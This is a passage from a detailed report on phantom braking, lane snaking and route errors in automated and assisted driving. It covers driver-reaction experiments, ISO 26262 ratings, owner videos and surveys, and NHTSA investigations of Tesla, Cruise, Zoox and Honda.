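In half the trials, participants also had to listen for particular letters. This reduced the time left by about 0.1 seconds and weakened the first steering correction by about 12 per cent. Each person's responses varied more from trial to trial than average responses varied from person to person. This makes it difficult to solve the problem by choosing better drivers, because even good drivers sometimes respond slowly.

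Participants left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent, but they expected a failure every time and had their hands on the wheel. Mole and colleagues used their model to predict that, with untested drivers, the car would leave the road in 1.3 per cent of failures that leave 2 seconds, or 4.4 per cent with the listening task. If surprise delayed the reaction by one more second, they predicted that more than 75 per cent of failures would end outside the lane on two typical British bends, one rural and one on a motorway.

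The rural estimate is an extrapolation, because a car that stops turning on that bend at 60 mph leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds, faster than in any of the experiment's failures. The model also treats the car as a point. The wheels of a car 1.9 metres wide reach the line after about 1.1 seconds, so the prediction is too optimistic in this respect.

The other part of Paula and colleagues' experiment came closer to this situation. Their simulated system limited sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², the maximum in the European rules they followed. With that limit, a car can follow a bend with a radius of 190 metres only up to about 24 metres per second (53 mph). The car went faster and ran wide into the oncoming lane, as a Volkswagen and a Tesla had done in the team's earlier road tests. All 31 drivers who had left the system on crossed the centre line.

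Of these, 29 had their hands off the wheel and took an average of 0.44 seconds to put them back and begin steering. Drivers spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the wrong lane. An oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed the line, so the average driver returned with about 0.8 seconds to spare. None of the drivers were distracted, and a phone or a conversation could easily use up that margin.

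A warning helps only if it comes early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations where the steering reached its limits. The cars requested a takeover 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane. Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to react to such a request, according to the paper, so in practice the cars failed without warning.

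Drivers also respond slowly when adaptive cruise control fails to brake for a car ahead. Mole and colleagues cite *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2019), a simulator study in which drivers took longer to brake than in manual driving, and longest in the less critical failures. Drivers may discount what they see because they expect the system to handle the car ahead, or they may be less alert. The study compares these two explanations.

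In all the steering experiments, the car drifts once, so they are relevant to snaking only when a swing is about to take the car over the line. They do not show whether a driver who has watched the car recover repeatedly would step in before the next swing. None of them includes a car taking a wrong exit, so they provide no evidence on route deviation.

Simulators can overstate how long drivers take to respond. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes a matched comparison in which drivers switched between automated and manual control about 30 per cent faster on the road than in the simulator, though the switches were not urgent. Experiments can also understate response times, because people who know they are being studied are more alert. This is probably why Weitzel's track drivers reacted faster than his model predicted.

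### False events, trust and monitoring

Most drivers in Fuchs and colleagues' experiment rated every kind of false braking as annoying or very annoying. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) lists reduced driver trust among the drawbacks of false emergency braking. The effect of lower trust on safety is less clear, because a driver who trusts the car less may watch the road more closely but may also switch off emergency braking and not have it when it is needed.

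Paula and colleagues' simulator study incidentally tested whether phantom braking makes drivers more careful. Sixteen of its 32 drivers experienced phantom braking before they reached the dangerous bend. Only three of the 32 were steering or had their hands resting on the wheel at the bend, so at least 13 of those 16 had their hands off it, even though they had seen the system fail earlier in the session. By then the system had driven several more kilometres without a mistake. One false event apparently did little to make these drivers more careful, though people have less reason for fear in a simulator than on a real road.

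More experience may have a larger effect. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers facing an unexpected takeover request for the first time take about a second longer to react than those who have already had one. A car that errs once a year gives its driver almost no practice. If it errs every day, the driver will probably be quicker to step in, or will stop using the system.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the number of false events and measure trust as it changes. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) describes a suitable method, in which students in a simulated Level 3 car played a tile game, responded to takeover requests and rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) combines the same kind of rating with body sensors.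 Replacing the takeover requests with phantom braking could show how many false events it takes before drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and how quickly that effect wears off.

### From experiments to safety ratings

Engineers use these results to decide how much effort to put into preventing a fault. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, they rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3, from no injuries to probable deaths), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is the share of driving spent in situations where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs.

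Controllability is the chance of avoiding harm through what the standard calls the "timely reactions of the persons involved", including the driver behind. A hazard is C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers can avoid harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent can, and C3 if fewer can. The three ratings give a grade from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. When all three are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them, so a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

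Take a car that brakes at 6.5 m/s² for no reason at 60 km/h with another car behind. Weitzel assumed that following drivers look away for a long time in 20 per cent of cases. His simulation estimated that 10 per cent of attentive drivers and 50 per cent of distracted ones would crash:

(0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.50) = 0.18

This makes the hazard C3, because only 82 per cent of drivers would avoid a crash. With the upper limits from the track, the result is

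(0.8 × 0.03) + (0.2 × 0.18) = 0.06

so 94 per cent would avoid it and the hazard becomes C2. Suppose engineers also choose S2, for severe injuries that people will probably survive, and E4, because cars spend more than a tenth of their time with another car behind. The total falls from 9 to 8, and the grade from C to B.

An experiment with usable data from 26 drivers has thus relaxed the requirements for a braking system. The rating depends on the conditions Weitzel could reproduce, and it might well have stayed at C3 if he had been able to include the 0.7-second gap. With full braking, the upper limit of 23 per cent would keep the rating at C3 even for attentive drivers.

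A simple pass-or-fail test needs more people. The calculation is the same one Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death. If all 29 drivers in a test avoid a crash, there is 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of all drivers would, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. Showing that at least 99 per cent would, with the same confidence, takes 299 drivers without a failure. If 97 per cent of drivers can control a hazard, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all 29 drivers in a test will, so many acceptable designs would fail.

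The same procedure applies to steering. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for NHTSA, Becker (2018) used the standard's early design steps on a generic lane-centring system.

ISO 26262 was written for faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Phantom braking often involves neither, as when a working radar leads the software to mistake a bridge for a stopped lorry. In 2013, Weitzel distinguished these cases from faults, calling them "functional insufficiency". A second radar of the same type would not help, because it would probably lead to the same mistake.

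ISO 21448, a later standard, covers this kind of misjudgement. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger it, such as a low bridge at the top of a slope, and judge how severe and controllable the result would be. They then improve the sensors or software, or restrict where the system operates. They also have to look for unknown triggers and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which takes a lot of driving on real roads.

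*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes one team's test of an emergency braking system. For the first 10 million kilometres, the software ran in shadow mode, recording each decision to brake without operating the brakes. Experts reviewed every recorded decision, with a second independent check, and calculated the ratio of justified to false ones. This review is a weak point because test engineers often have to rely on their own judgement of whether braking was justified. Shadow mode also cannot show how following drivers would have reacted to the braking.

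## Videos, interviews and surveys from drivers

Owners who film their own cars or answer questions about them have experienced these events on ordinary roads, whereas people in an experiment know that researchers are watching them, and many expect something to go wrong. But owners also choose which events to report. A driver may post footage of nearly hitting a barrier but forget that the car braked needlessly on an empty road.

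### 277 clips from five platforms

Xiang and colleagues used drivers' videos to study "micro accidents". They searched YouTube, Twitter and the Chinese platforms Douyin, Bilibili and Youku, using combinations of keywords such as "Tesla" plus "slow". For each search they checked the first ten pages of results, then five more at a time as long as they kept finding relevant videos. They included only videos that were posted by ordinary users and showed the road, the steering wheel and the central screen from the driver's seat.

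The search produced 490 videos. After removing duplicates and videos without a clear view of the road, the researchers had 277 clips, each running from about 20 seconds before an event to 10 seconds after it. They sorted the clips into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable lane keeping | Erratic movement in the lane, driving across the line | 85 | 30.7% |
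| Risky lane or route action | Wrong lane change, wrong choice at a fork | 118 | 42.6% |
| Emergency braking | Sharp stop after the system missed an obstacle | 55 | 19.9% |
| Rule violation | Running a red light, driving against traffic | 19 | 6.9% |

Snaking counts as unstable lane keeping, and a wrong exit counts as a risky lane or route action. Phantom braking doesn't clearly fit any class, because the braking class covers stops for real obstacles. Unnecessary sharp slowing is instead one of the features the researchers noted for each clip.

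The shares partly reflect the search keywords. These included "change lane" and "lane change", but the only term close to unwanted braking was "slow", and none described weaving. A search for "phantom braking" would presumably have given a different mix.

Each clip received labels for 15 features, such as the weather, the type of road and whether the car's screen showed misread lane lines. Two researchers labelled 50 clips and agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.95. Four students with driving licences then labelled the rest, and the researchers checked their work. The kappa figure doesn't cover the choice of class, which is the harder judgement.

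### What the classifier learned

Xiang and colleagues then trained a program called XGBoost to predict a clip's class from its features. XGBoost builds decision trees, which are short chains of questions such as whether the car misread the lane lines. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The final model had 30 trees, each at most four questions deep. The researchers split the clips into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

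The model classified 73.7 per cent of clips correctly. Always guessing the largest class would have scored 42.6 per cent, so the features carry some information. The macro-F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, was only 56 per cent, probably because the model rarely recognises rule violations. If it missed all 19 of them and classified 77 per cent of the other clips correctly, its accuracy would be 72 per cent and it would find, on average, 58 per cent of the clips in each class. The reported figures of 73.7 and 57.8 per cent are close to these, so the findings about rule violations have little support.

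Even the 73.7 per cent overstates the model's performance, because some features nearly restate the class. These features record whether the car was off-centre in its lane, planned a wrong route or braked sharply. A model that classifies an event as "emergency braking" because the car braked sharply has just learned how the events were labelled. A stricter test would use only what was known before the event, such as the weather, the road and the traffic.

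The researchers used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to see which features drove the predictions. SHAP is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's prediction for one clip and its average prediction. To calculate the shares, SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order.

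Take an invented clip in which the car misreads the lane lines on a rural road. Suppose the model's average probability for unstable lane keeping is 31 per cent. Knowing only about the lane lines raises it to 60, knowing only about the road raises it to 35, and knowing both raises it to 70. Then

credit for the lane lines = ½ × [(60 − 31) + (70 − 35)] = 32 points

credit for the rural road = ½ × [(35 − 31) + (70 − 60)] = 7 points

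The SHAP credits add up to 39 points, the whole rise from 31 to 70. They describe how the model reaches its answer, so they will also reflect any quirk of the sample that the model has learned.

For the real clips, the method linked these conditions to each class:

| Class | Conditions that went with it | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable lane keeping | Unclear lane lines, obscured camera, certain road types | Sounded a warning |
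| Risky lane or route action | Rural roads, unclear lane lines, obscured camera, complex junctions, motorway forks | Nothing, so the driver had to act |
| Emergency braking | Heavy traffic, misread objects and signs | Slowed or braked, not always reasonably |
| Rule violation | Urban roads, mistakes in turning or changing lanes | Nothing |

The link between unclear lane lines and unstable lane keeping supports the idea that snaking often results from poor perception. But every clip in the sample shows an event, so the model can be used only to identify the kind of event, not to find what makes an event more likely.

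Clips of events alone can easily mislead, as the weather result shows. Bad weather lowered the model's score for risky lane or route actions, and Xiang and colleagues concluded that it was not the reason for them. Suppose that 100 hours of driving in clear weather produce 30 lane-keeping events, 40 lane or route events and 30 others, and that 100 hours in heavy rain produce 90, 60 and 50. Rain would then raise the rate of lane or route events by half, but their share of all events would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. A model given only clips of events would therefore give these events a lower score in rain.

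### Could a viewer see it coming?

The clips rarely show the driver, so Xiang and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to stand in for the drivers. They picked 40 clips at random and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event, roughly the time a person needs to perceive and judge a risk. Each worker watched one clip, rated it on seven-point scales and earned 50 cents. They kept 421 of the 480 responses, 189 for shortened clips and 232 for full ones.

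The average risk rating was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the full ones. The difference is statistically significant, but small given that viewers of the full clips had just watched the car go wrong. Only 61 of the 189 workers who saw a shortened clip expected an event. Their risk ratings depended more on how bad an event would be than on how likely it was. They rated an event as more likely when the car's screen showed misread lane lines (4.78) than when it showed no fault (3.94), so a display of what the car detects might help a driver anticipate snaking.

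The paper's highlights report the 61 of 189 as showing that two-thirds of "drivers" failed to recognise risky situations. The raters were online workers who were not driving, and the instructions had asked them to judge risk, which probably made them more alert than an owner on a familiar commute. The study also had no clips of uneventful driving for comparison. If a third of workers would expect an event in any clip, the shortened clips contained no useful warning. This would be unsurprising for phantom braking, because a viewer watching an empty road has nothing to notice.

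The check for careless workers also distorts the count. Workers had to describe the event they expected, or the weather and the road if they expected none, and the researchers discarded wrong answers. They planned six responses per clip, so they must have discarded about 51 of 240 for the shortened clips, compared with 8 of 240 for the full ones. If all 51 came from workers who expected no event, including them would lower the share who foresaw an event from 32 to 25 per cent.

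The instructions also called the automation Level 3, as the paper does, though US regulators treat it as Level 2. This matters for the answers about blame because a worker who knows the scale would hold a Level 3 car responsible for more.

The researchers could test their assumption that micro accidents come before severe ones by following the same cars for years. It would be cheaper to label videos of actual crashes with the same 15 features and check whether the conditions behind the crashes match those behind the micro accidents.

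### What gets filmed

Brown and Laurier (2017), in *The Trouble with Autopilots*, used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car, the project that became Waymo, to study how the people inside these cars and the drivers around them made sense of what the cars did. According to Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*, Brown collected 93 videos, most of them of Autopilot and nine of Google's cars. Many were reviews and travelogues with long uneventful stretches, so they were closer to ordinary driving than clips chosen because something notable happened.

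Zhou, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *Takeover Transition in Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 102 YouTube videos about autonomous vehicles to find the topics that viewers discussed, including how well people understand what the automation can do. The data are opinions about footage, so they cannot be used to estimate how often anything happens on the road.

Videos from drivers can mislead viewers about the cause of a close call, and this was already apparent soon after Tesla released Autopilot in 2015. In *Human at the Wheel*, a post to a mailing list, Crandall (2015) observed that each of the new clips built up to a "close call" that seemed to be the software's fault, but that in nearly every one the driver was misusing the system.

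This filter can be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 phantom brakings happen and 100 of them nearly cause a crash. If owners post one in ten of the near-crashes and one in a thousand of the rest, there will be 10 clips of near-crashes online and about 10 of harmless events. A viewer would conclude that half of all phantom brakings nearly end in a crash, when the true share is 1 per cent.

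Researchers avoid this filter when they install the cameras themselves. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, analysed video from a Tesla Model S that drivers used in Autopilot mode on open roads, with cameras placed to record how control passed between driver and car. Such recordings include uneventful driving, so researchers can calculate how often events occur. But one instrumented car covers few miles, and rare events may never occur in them.

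### What drivers told interviewers

Interviews can cover what a video clip leaves out, such as what the driver was thinking and whether the driver used the system again. Four papers draw on the same 103 interviews, which researchers at Delft University of Technology held with users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving Beta, an earlier version of Tesla's supervised city-driving system. The papers are *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) and *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025). *Meaningful human control* leaves out four interviews held in German. Because the papers share interviews, agreement among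 them is not independent confirmation.

The researchers found their 103 interviewees through Tesla forums and social media. Their average age was 42, 91 per cent were men and 30 per cent were engineers. Suryana and colleagues add that Tesla had picked the beta users partly by their safety scores, so they probably drove more carefully than most drivers.

One interviewee was on an interstate in perfect weather when the car braked from 80 mph to about 40, "almost instantly", with other cars behind. Even at 0.9 g this would take about two seconds, and drivers in the track experiments judged braking poorly, so the figures may be off. If the speeds are right, a follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds loses 27 metres of gap. A driver one second behind would avoid a collision by 9 metres, and a driver half a second behind would hit the car.

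Drivers have also reported snaking. One described the wheel "squirming" back and forth on the approach to junctions. Another had an arm on the armrest when the car swerved hard enough to bend the driver's wrist. The driver then checked the dashcam recording and found nothing that could have caused the swerve.

The most telling account of route deviation involves a car that missed a left turn, computed a new route and suddenly turned left across several lanes. The correction created the danger, as it would if a car detected a motorway exit too late. Another driver knew of a freeway corner where the map was wrong and switched Autopilot off there every time.

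Nordhoff also counted how often each reason for switching off the automation came up. Harsh deceleration had 25 mentions, unwanted lane changes 21, erratic steering 18, taking the wrong route 15 and steering into adjacent traffic 11. A program searched for a term for the reason within ten words of a term for disengagement, so these are counts of mentions, not of events or people. Running red lights or stop signs has only 3 mentions, although Nordhoff and De Winter quote four drivers on it. "Other turning situations" has 186, perhaps because people also use the word "turning" when they talk about turning the system off.

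The interviews are more informative about what drivers did after an event. The driver who slowed to 40 mph on the interstate stopped using the system for about a month. Another used it only when nobody was behind. Owners like these avoid the conditions in which phantom braking could cause a crash, so a low crash count among them reflects their caution as much as the software. A driverless taxi has no owner to take such precautions.

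The interviews also fit the idea that frequent errors keep drivers alert. Nordhoff and colleagues found that people became complacent with Autopilot over time, and some put weights on the steering wheel or slept, whereas FSD Beta needed constant supervision. Road type could also explain the difference, though, because Autopilot was mainly for highways, while FSD Beta also drove on city streets, where people have more reason to pay attention.

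Interviewees could not know what would have happened if they had not taken over. One took over to avoid what looked like a head-on collision but still thought the car would probably have corrected itself. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some interventions may have been unnecessary. Many drivers also blamed phantom braking on Tesla's move from radar to cameras alone, but they had no way to test this. Owners who have read the theory online are likely to repeat it.

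### How common owners say the events are

Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a survey of Tesla owners conducted through forums and social media in April and May 2016, about six months after Autopilot's release. Of the 121 owners who completed it, 94 per cent were men and more than half called themselves computer experts. Among those who had used Autopilot, 62.4 per cent had seen it do something unexpected at least once.

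They described 91 cases. In 74.4 per cent the trouble was with detecting the lane, as when the car swerved, crossed lines or tried to take an exit. Sudden braking and uncomfortable changes of speed made up 15.6 per cent. The split between steering and speed is close to that in the clips and the interviews, although the three counts measure different things:

| Source | Unit | Steering, lane or route | Speed or braking |
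|---|---|---|---|
| Dikmen | Cases in a 2016 survey | 74% | 16% |
| Nordhoff | Mentions of five unwanted steering or route behaviours and of harsh deceleration | 73% | 27% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Video clips | 73% | 20% |

These figures match partly by luck, since different search terms or categories would have changed any of them. Still, owners who talk about their cars' mistakes probably mention steering and lanes more often than braking. It is uncertain whether the cars make more steering and lane mistakes, because a driver with a hand on the wheel feels even small movements of it.

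None of the 91 cases ended badly, and most of the owners did not think them very risky. If the cases were a random sample, an outcome this good would still be consistent with quite a dangerous event. By the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death, the upper limit on the share that end badly, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/91) ≈ 0.032

or about 1 in 31. Ruling out anything above the invented rate of 3 crashes per 1,000 phantom brakings would take about 1,000 cases without one. And the sample was not random, because an owner whose Autopilot had caused a serious crash might well have left the forum, the brand or the road.

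Bloomberg surveyed 5,000 owners of Tesla's Model 3 in 2019. Business Insider reported that 13 per cent said Autopilot had put them in a dangerous situation, 28 per cent said it had saved them from one, and more than 90 per cent said it made them safer. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Tesla Owners Say Autopilot Makes Them Feel Safer*, hundreds recalled phantom braking, veering or a failure to stop for a hazard, and six said Autopilot had contributed to a collision.

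Thirteen per cent of the 5,000 owners, or 650 people, reported a danger, roughly 108 for every owner who reported a collision. This ratio isn't equivalent to a layer of Hydén's pyramid, because it counts people rather than events and each owner decided what counted as dangerous. Both the 28 per cent who felt saved and the 13 per cent who felt endangered were guessing at what would have happened otherwise, so there is no good reason to rely on one figure and reject the other.

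Academic surveys can screen out the most relevant owners. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers…*, recruited drivers through QR codes at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, links in owners' forums and messages to Toyota employees. They kept 628 of 1,557 questionnaires. They removed, among others, people who used the automation less than once a month. This rule suits a study of regular users, but it also excludes anyone who gave up on the system because it kept braking for no reason.

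Driver surveys tend to produce positive results, which should be read with caution. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, over 80 per cent of respondents felt safe and relaxed most of the time, and 8 per cent felt anxious. About 89 per cent trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, but only a little over 70 per cent trusted it to stay centred in its lane, which fits the larger share of steering problems in the other material.

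### Uses for a biased sample

These sources overrepresent some events and underrepresent others. Uploaders favour dramatic events over harmless ones, and beta testers look for faults. One interviewee tried each software update on the same stretches of road and repeated those where it had done badly. But drivers who die in a crash cannot post a clip of it, and people who have stopped using a system rarely answer questions about it. No single correction can remove both kinds of bias, so counts from clips or volunteers cannot give a rate, a trend or a ratio of events to crashes.

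A single clip can still prove that a fault exists. Slashdot's *Dashcam Video Shows Tesla Steering Toward Lane Divider* reports that in April 2018 a Tesla owner who posts on Reddit as Beastpilot noticed Autopilot sometimes steering towards the divider where a carpool exit splits off to the left of a Seattle-area freeway. Autopilot seemed to treat the space between the diverging lanes as a lane. Days earlier, Autopilot had steered a Model X into a concrete divider at a very similar junction in Mountain View, California, killing Walter Huang.

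For studying precursors, this is more useful than a percentage because it gives a place, a repeatable error and a plausible mechanism that the harmless event shares with a fatal one. It does not show that the harmless version came first, since the owner noticed it after the crash, or how often Autopilot made the mistake. Engineers could still drive the same exit with each new version of the software. Regulators can also use owners' reports to decide what to investigate, as NHTSA did in February 2022 when it opened a phantom braking investigation.

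Researchers could also get rates from owners if the owners saved all their recordings instead of choosing which to keep. Suppose 100 owners, picked at random from registration records, each agreed to do this for a month, including recordings from a rear camera. If each drove 1,000 miles with the automation on, and the cars braked for nothing at the invented rate of 0.6 times per 1,000 miles, the month would yield about 60 phantom brakings. The researchers would know how many miles the cars had driven, and the rear footage would show how close the following cars came, which the clips from the five platforms do not.

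## Unexpected braking in complaints, investigations and fleet records

NHTSA can order a manufacturer to hand over its complaints, repair records and vehicle data, while a researcher who wants owners to save every recording has to find volunteers. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks serious, the office moves on to an engineering analysis, and it can press the manufacturer for a recall. A software recall usually means an update. Since 2021 the agency's Standing General Order has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

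Between 2022 and 2026, the agency used these powers on phantom braking in Teslas, hard braking in two robotaxi fleets and false emergency braking in Hondas. The Tesla case produced tens of thousands of reports and no known crash, while Cruise's robotaxi fleet had ten crashes and fewer than 8,000 hard-braking events.

### Tesla

In late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars braked on highways for no apparent reason. The agency opened an evaluation on February 16, 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the report that opened the evaluation, counted 354 complaints over nine months about the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. None involved a crash. Owners said the braking happened at random and without warning, often repeatedly in a single drive.

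NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, more than four years later. By then it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 without duplicates. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many owners mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

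The agency gave "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as a reason for closing the case. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and that it could act again.

Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This gives some support to the owners who blamed the switch in interviews, but timing alone cannot rule out other software changes made in the same months.

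The complaint counts don't reliably show how often the cars braked unexpectedly. According to the closing report, complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by the day the case opened. The opening report gave 354, and the closing report does not explain the difference. Complaints also rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and the press coverage. Owners probably complain more when they learn that somebody is collecting complaints.

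In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The investigation covers a fixed set of cars, so falling sales cannot explain the drop. The software probably improved, but some owners will also have got used to the slowing and stopped reporting it. The updates made the cars safer only if they still braked as reliably as before for real obstacles, and NHTSA published no figures on that.

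NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) asked Tesla about 148 video clips that an earlier review, apparently Tesla's own, had classed as false slowdowns. It requested the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after for each clip, as well as the latest known mileage of each car. The answers could have shown how severity varied and how many reports there were per mile, but the closing report gives only the typical range of severity. The most severe slowdowns matter more for crashes than typical ones do. One owner told the Delft researchers in an interview about losing about 40 mph.

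The count of zero collisions also depends on how the defect is defined. The 2024 request covered emergency braking where relevant, but the closing report treats it as a separate system with its own warnings and excludes it from the alleged defect. If a Tesla's emergency braking activated falsely and another car ran into it, that crash would fall outside this investigation.

### Robotaxis that braked for the vehicle behind

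On December 12, 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, after three crashes in which another road user hit a Cruise car from behind. In each case, the car had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from the rear, and a safety driver was at the wheel.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the closing report, covers 7,632 hard-braking events in a fleet of 1,194 vehicles. Cruise selected the events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, and caused an injury. The agency also examined cases in which Cruise cars had become stuck in the road and found no resulting crashes or injuries.

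Cruise recalled the software on August 9, 2024. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes of the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision because the follower was so near, or the software could react mistakenly to something ahead that was unrelated to the follower.

In the first two cases, the closeness of the vehicle behind helped to trigger the braking. This makes the braking far more dangerous than a reaction to a shadow, which happens at a random moment when there may be nobody behind. Multiplying the number of phantom braking events by the share of traffic that tailgates would therefore greatly underestimate the risk for Cruise.

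Cruise did not accept that its cars had a safety defect. It showed NHTSA data indicating that they braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that updates had reduced the rate further. Cruise said it filed the recall, which NHTSA had requested, to resolve the investigation. The recalled versions were already out of use when it filed. Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related between June 2021 and October 2023, compared with NHTSA's ten.

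The company may have been right about the rate, but a comparison with human drivers also has to consider when the braking happens. People rarely brake hard because a cyclist has come up close behind them, so a cyclist has no reason to expect it.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a very similar problem on a smaller scale. In its chronology for the regulator, Zoox described the two crashes that prompted the investigation. On April 24, 2024, in Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, causing the crash.

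Both vehicles had safety drivers. Zoox introduced a temporary measure the day after each crash, and updated its test fleet in July and its driverless vehicles in November. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred and that it considered neither a defect because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports a final count of four collisions, up from the two that prompted the investigation. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in all 258 of its vehicles in March 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation at the end of that month. Zoox had supplied data on its hard-braking events, but the closing report does not give their number, so its ratio of crashes to events cannot be compared with Cruise's.

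One of the four Zoox collisions did not have to be reported under the Standing General Order, so a count based only on the mandatory reports would have missed it. NHTSA learned of the collision because the agency was already investigating.

Hard braking can also hurt the people inside the car even when nobody hits it. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles, and that some needed months off work. NHTSA's tables for the Cruise and Zoox cases list no injuries without a crash, so they may leave out much of the harm.

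### False emergency braking in ordinary cars

NHTSA opened an investigation of Honda's automatic emergency braking five days after it opened the Tesla case. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) counted 278 complaints about the Accord and CR-V, with six crashes. The investigation covered an estimated 1,732,000 cars.

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on April 15, 2024, according to a copy of the document published by the car news site autoevolution. By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. Adding reports from Honda and other sources, and counting each car once, brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The agency also extended the case to newer model years.

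Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limits. Owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both sides could be partly right. A system that brakes for a car turning off the road ahead is responding to a real object and may be working as designed, but a driver who can see that the car will be gone in a second experiences the braking as an error.

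A second Honda case concerns the Insight and the Passport. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025, with 475 reports about an estimated 295,125 vehicles (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). Three reports alleged a crash. Honda again pointed to customers' understanding of the system.

*Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), a page on the consumer site CarComplaints, lists the Insight and Passport case as pending with no recall, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the CR-V and Accord case. The agency closed another investigation of false emergency braking in December 2024, after fifteen months. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists the 69 reports that investigation drew on.

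### Crashes per event

Dividing crashes by events gives a first estimate of the probability that an event leads to a crash:

| Case | What NHTSA counted | Count | Crashes | Crashes per 10,000 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Owners' complaints and company reports | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Cruise | Hard-braking events, justified or not | 7,632 | 10 | 13 | 6 to 24 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Owners' complaints and company reports | 475 | 3 alleged | 63 | 13 to 180 |
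| Honda CR-V and Accord | Owners' complaints to NHTSA | 1,294 | 31 alleged | 240 | 160 to 340 |

The range for Cruise accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of crashes. If the true average for that much braking were 4.8 crashes, ten or more would occur one time in 40. If it were 18.4, ten or fewer would also occur one time in 40. Dividing 4.8 and 18.4 by 7,632 gives the range of about 6 to 24 crashes per 10,000.

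For Tesla there is no crash to count, so the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death can give only an upper limit. At 95 per cent confidence it is close to 3 divided by the number of reports, a shortcut known as the rule of three:

upper limit = 3 / 25,900 ≈ 1.2 per 10,000

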